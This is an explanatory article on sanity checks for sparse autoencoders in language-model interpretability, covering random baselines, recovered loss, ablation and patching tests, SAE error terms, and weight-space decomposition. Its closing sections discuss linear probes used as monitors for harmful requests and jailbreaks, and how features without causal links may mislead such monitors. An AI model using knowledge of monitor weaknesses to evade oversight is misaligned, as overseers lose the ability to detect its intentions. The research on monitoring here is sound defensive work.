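*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. It first tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of which were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

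They then trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fixing either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. One of the tests was causal editing, which copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

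| SAE | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs holds mainly for the milder version. The fully fixed versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table. The milder version is far from random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02.

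The random baselines came closer to full training when the task was to classify texts with a single latent. Accuracy was 70 percent with a random decoder, the same as with full training, and 65 percent with a random encoder. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a given concept by chance.

### Training the same dictionary on other vectors

Someone with a new dictionary for the residual stream can run a similar comparison latent by latent. It requires three more SAEs of the same type, width and sparsity:

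- One trained on the embedding, x₀, shows which features are available before any layer has run.
- One trained on the same layer of a random model shows which features need no learned weights. The random weights should match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, because Heap and colleagues found that models randomised in this way resembled the trained model more than the step 0 version did.
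- One trained on the real model from different starting values shows how well latents match when nothing but chance has changed.

This check matches each latent in the original dictionary to the latent in each other dictionary whose activations correlate with it most strongly on the same texts. A latent fails if its match in the embedding dictionary or the random-model dictionary is about as good as its match in the repeated run. Its description may be correct, but the same feature would have appeared even if the layers had learned nothing.

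The random model is the stricter baseline for features of the context, because its attention layers also mix earlier tokens into the stream, though with untrained weights. If a feature for a text's topic also appears in the random model, it may reflect only which words occurred nearby.

A feature that fails this check may still affect the model's predictions. Those predictions depend on the current token, and a feature that comes straight from the embedding can carry information about that token.

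### Comparing losses

Researchers should report explained variance together with recovered loss, because a dictionary can explain most of the variance while capturing nothing of a layer's own contribution, as in the 95/5 example. A dictionary fails this check if it reproduces most of the variance but the model predicts much worse when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A random model can't serve as a baseline for recovered loss because, as Heap and colleagues point out, it predicts badly with or without the reconstruction and so has no performance to recover.

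Inherited content inflates recovered loss on the residual stream too, so it helps to also measure how much the loss rises when only the update of interest is removed. In the earlier invented figures, the SAE for the stream added 0.20 to the loss, four times the 0.05 added by removing the MLP's output. The SAE's high recovered loss therefore can't show that it captured what the MLP contributes.

A dictionary that does well on both measures may still not be useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about, although newer SAEs have improved both reconstruction and the model's loss at a given sparsity.

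### Changing a feature and measuring the effect

To test whether the model uses a feature, one removes it and runs the remaining layers. If latent i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the changed stream is

x′ = x − fᵢ dᵢ

Subtracting the feature from the original stream, instead of from the reconstruction, keeps the SAE's error out of the comparison. One then records how much the latents of later layers and the model's predictions change. As a control, one subtracts a random vector of the same length. The feature fails the test if removing it has no more effect than the control.

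The following invented results compare two latents at the same layer. The matches are correlations. The last two rows give the average KL divergence in nats, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved.

| Test | "Capitalised word" | "Text in French" |
|---|---|---|
| Description score (AUROC) | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Best match in a repeated run | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Best match in the embedding dictionary | 0.97 | 0.15 |
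| Best match in the random-model dictionary | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Change in predictions when removed | 0.002 | 0.140 |
| Change for a random vector of equal length | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The "capitalised word" latent describes the text, since the embedding dictionary contains practically the same latent and removing it affects the predictions no more than a random change does. "Text in French" ranks slightly lower on description alone, but it has no close match in either baseline and has a large effect on the predictions.

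The feature's failure in the causal test applies only to this layer and these texts. An earlier layer may already have used the capital letter, or the feature may matter when a prompt asks the model to copy a name exactly. So it makes sense to include texts on which the model would need the feature if it used the feature at all.

A feature can also pass a causal test for the wrong reason. Patching replaces a feature's value with its value from another text, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that this can have the intended effect on the output and still be misleading. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the verb, but it is 0 on all ordinary text. Patching along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, from a plural sentence into a singular one changes the singular activation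 from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model switches to a plural verb.

Patching can make a direction seem to represent a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, one coordinate of an activation might differ between singular and plural sentences without affecting the verb, while a second coordinate can change the verb but is always 0 on real text. Patching along the diagonal between them changes the verb, because it turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. The diagonal therefore seems to represent number, although the model never uses it this way on real text. Patching each coordinate separately reveals the problem, because neither patch has any effect. This illusion is likely in the residual stream, which can carry inherited content that later layers no longer read. It also helps to check that the patched activation resembles those that occur on real text.

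### What the SAE leaves out

The SAE's error, ε = x − x̂, is the part of the stream that no latent describes. If the error were only noise, replacing x with x̂ would do little harm. One can check this by comparing the replacement with adding a random vector of the same length as ε to the stream. If the replacement does much more harm, the error contains something the model uses, and an account based only on the latents is incomplete.

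Researchers found such a case when they traced how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where "go" is correct and "goes" is not. Removing the errors of the residual stream SAEs from the circuit destroyed the model's performance, while removing the errors at MLP and attention outputs did much less damage. Restoring a small group of SAE features in the late-middle layers fully undid the damage. This may be because the errors contain unfinished features that several layers build together, which the later SAEs can represent once they are complete. The researchers also considered whether the errors might contain combinations of simpler features, but their probe results were inconclusive.

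Their work also shows how an average can hide failures. They measured the share of the model's performance that a circuit of about 1,000 nodes reproduced. The average share fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when they kept only prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. On these prompts, the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely otherwise.

The errors can also contain information that a monitor needs. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise harmful requests, some on SAE reconstructions and some on the stream itself. The probes trained on reconstructions did significantly worse on new kinds of prompts, so the SAEs must have discarded or distorted something relevant.

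### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers run all these checks after decomposing the activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the problem arises earlier, because decomposing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations rather than the features the model uses to compute.

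In one of the post's examples, a model receives points (x, y) that always lie on a complicated curve. The model treats x and y as unrelated, but anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and may think it important, even though it is a property of the data. Skip connections make such cases more likely, because they preserve relationships in the input that no layer has used.

A decomposition can also capture the right information but divide it into features the model doesn't use. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can use one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time, or one for each colour and shape, so that two are active. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, the penalty is λ for the combinations and 2λ for the separate properties,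 so training favours the combinations.

An SAE trained only on an MLP's hidden activations has no way to identify which directions affect the MLP's output. In the post's example, ten neurons together approximate x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the output, and the MLP's second matrix determines which one. With thousands of such functions in superposition, the SAE's dictionary might contain many directions that almost make sense and interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

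Some replies to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* accept its examples but not its pessimism. One is that an SAE that divides colour and shape differently has still found the right information. Another is that one could, in principle, tell from the activations alone that colour and shape vary independently. One of the post's writers answers that the model might not use this structure even if it is there, but agrees that the post's argument is not conclusive. The post lists transcoders, crosscoders and SAEs trained on their effect on the whole model as attempts to use more information, but says the existing versions probably don't solve every example.

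### Decomposing the weights instead

The post's more radical proposal is to decompose the weights, since they contain everything the model can do. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a model as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to reproduce the model's output using only a few of them on any input. The method found the known mechanisms of three toy models, with a small error. But every component is as large as the whole model, so the method takes a lot of compute.

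A later version, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises, splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form u vᵀ and learns to predict which pieces an input requires. Such a piece acts on an activation x as follows:

(u vᵀ) x = (v · x) u

It takes the dot product of x with v and outputs u scaled by the result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

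Bushnaq and colleagues also use a stricter test of whether a piece is needed. Suppose two pieces contribute 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so both may seem unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output by 5. They therefore require that the model still works when they remove any combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces, wholly or in part. During training, they search for the combinations that do the most damage, whereas the earlier version tried random ones.

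They report that, under standard training objectives, their method achieves a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders, and that its parts are about equally interpretable. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

Decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations avoids much of the problem of inherited content. A skip connection has no weights, so content that it only carries past a layer gets no component there. A component appears only where a matrix reads the content or writes something to the residual stream.

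The method still depends on data, because one needs texts to find out which components matter. A mechanism that none of those texts triggers would look unnecessary. A commenter on the Apollo post adds that weights alone do not show whether a model is safe. Two classifiers could have identical weights, yet one could be harmless and the other dangerous, depending on what they classify. A model with 67 million parameters is also tiny by current standards, so we don't yet know whether the method works at the scale where people now use SAEs.

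### Why Google DeepMind put less into SAE research

The Google DeepMind team reached its doubts by testing whether SAEs help with a practical task. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE latents to ignore accidental patterns and so to cope better with new prompts. The results went the other way:

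- An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on the new prompts.
- A single latent was not enough to fit the training data.
- About 20 latents could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The team did find SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in its datasets, such as formatting differences that gave away which requests were harmful. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such tasks using simple methods without SAEs.

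Smith and colleagues say that their own experiment would not have been enough to make them change direction. They also cite other groups' negative results on probing, steering and making models forget information, known defects of SAEs, and how few times SAEs had beaten good baselines. They decided to put less work into improving SAEs and more into other topics, such as comparing models with one another and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They still expect SAEs to help explore unexplained behaviour. The team released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025.

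Marks, who worked on an earlier method for finding circuits of SAE features, objects that the classification test reveals little about SAEs, because even a dictionary that described the activations perfectly might not give better classifiers than an ordinary probe. He thinks it really tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. He sees more promise for SAEs in cases where one cannot train a probe for the unwanted concept because no labelled data can isolate it. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replies that SAEs ought to be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests they failed to find the right concepts.

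### When inherited features are good enough

A feature that fails the causal test can still be useful for monitoring. For example, the harmfulness of a user's request is a property of the text, so a monitor can detect it whether or not later layers use this information. The near-perfect performance of the linear probes supports this, and Smith and colleagues expect that such probes could already monitor the most capable models with little compute.

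*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that features without a clean causal link to the model's computation could mislead even a monitor. The risk is greater when the monitor is meant to detect what the model is about to do, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. In the discussion with Marks, another reader suggested judging SAEs by how well they predict the model's own behaviour, such as predicting, when the model has read only part of a prompt, whether it will refuse the request. A behaviour monitor needs this kind of test, because labels for the text alone can't show whether it works.
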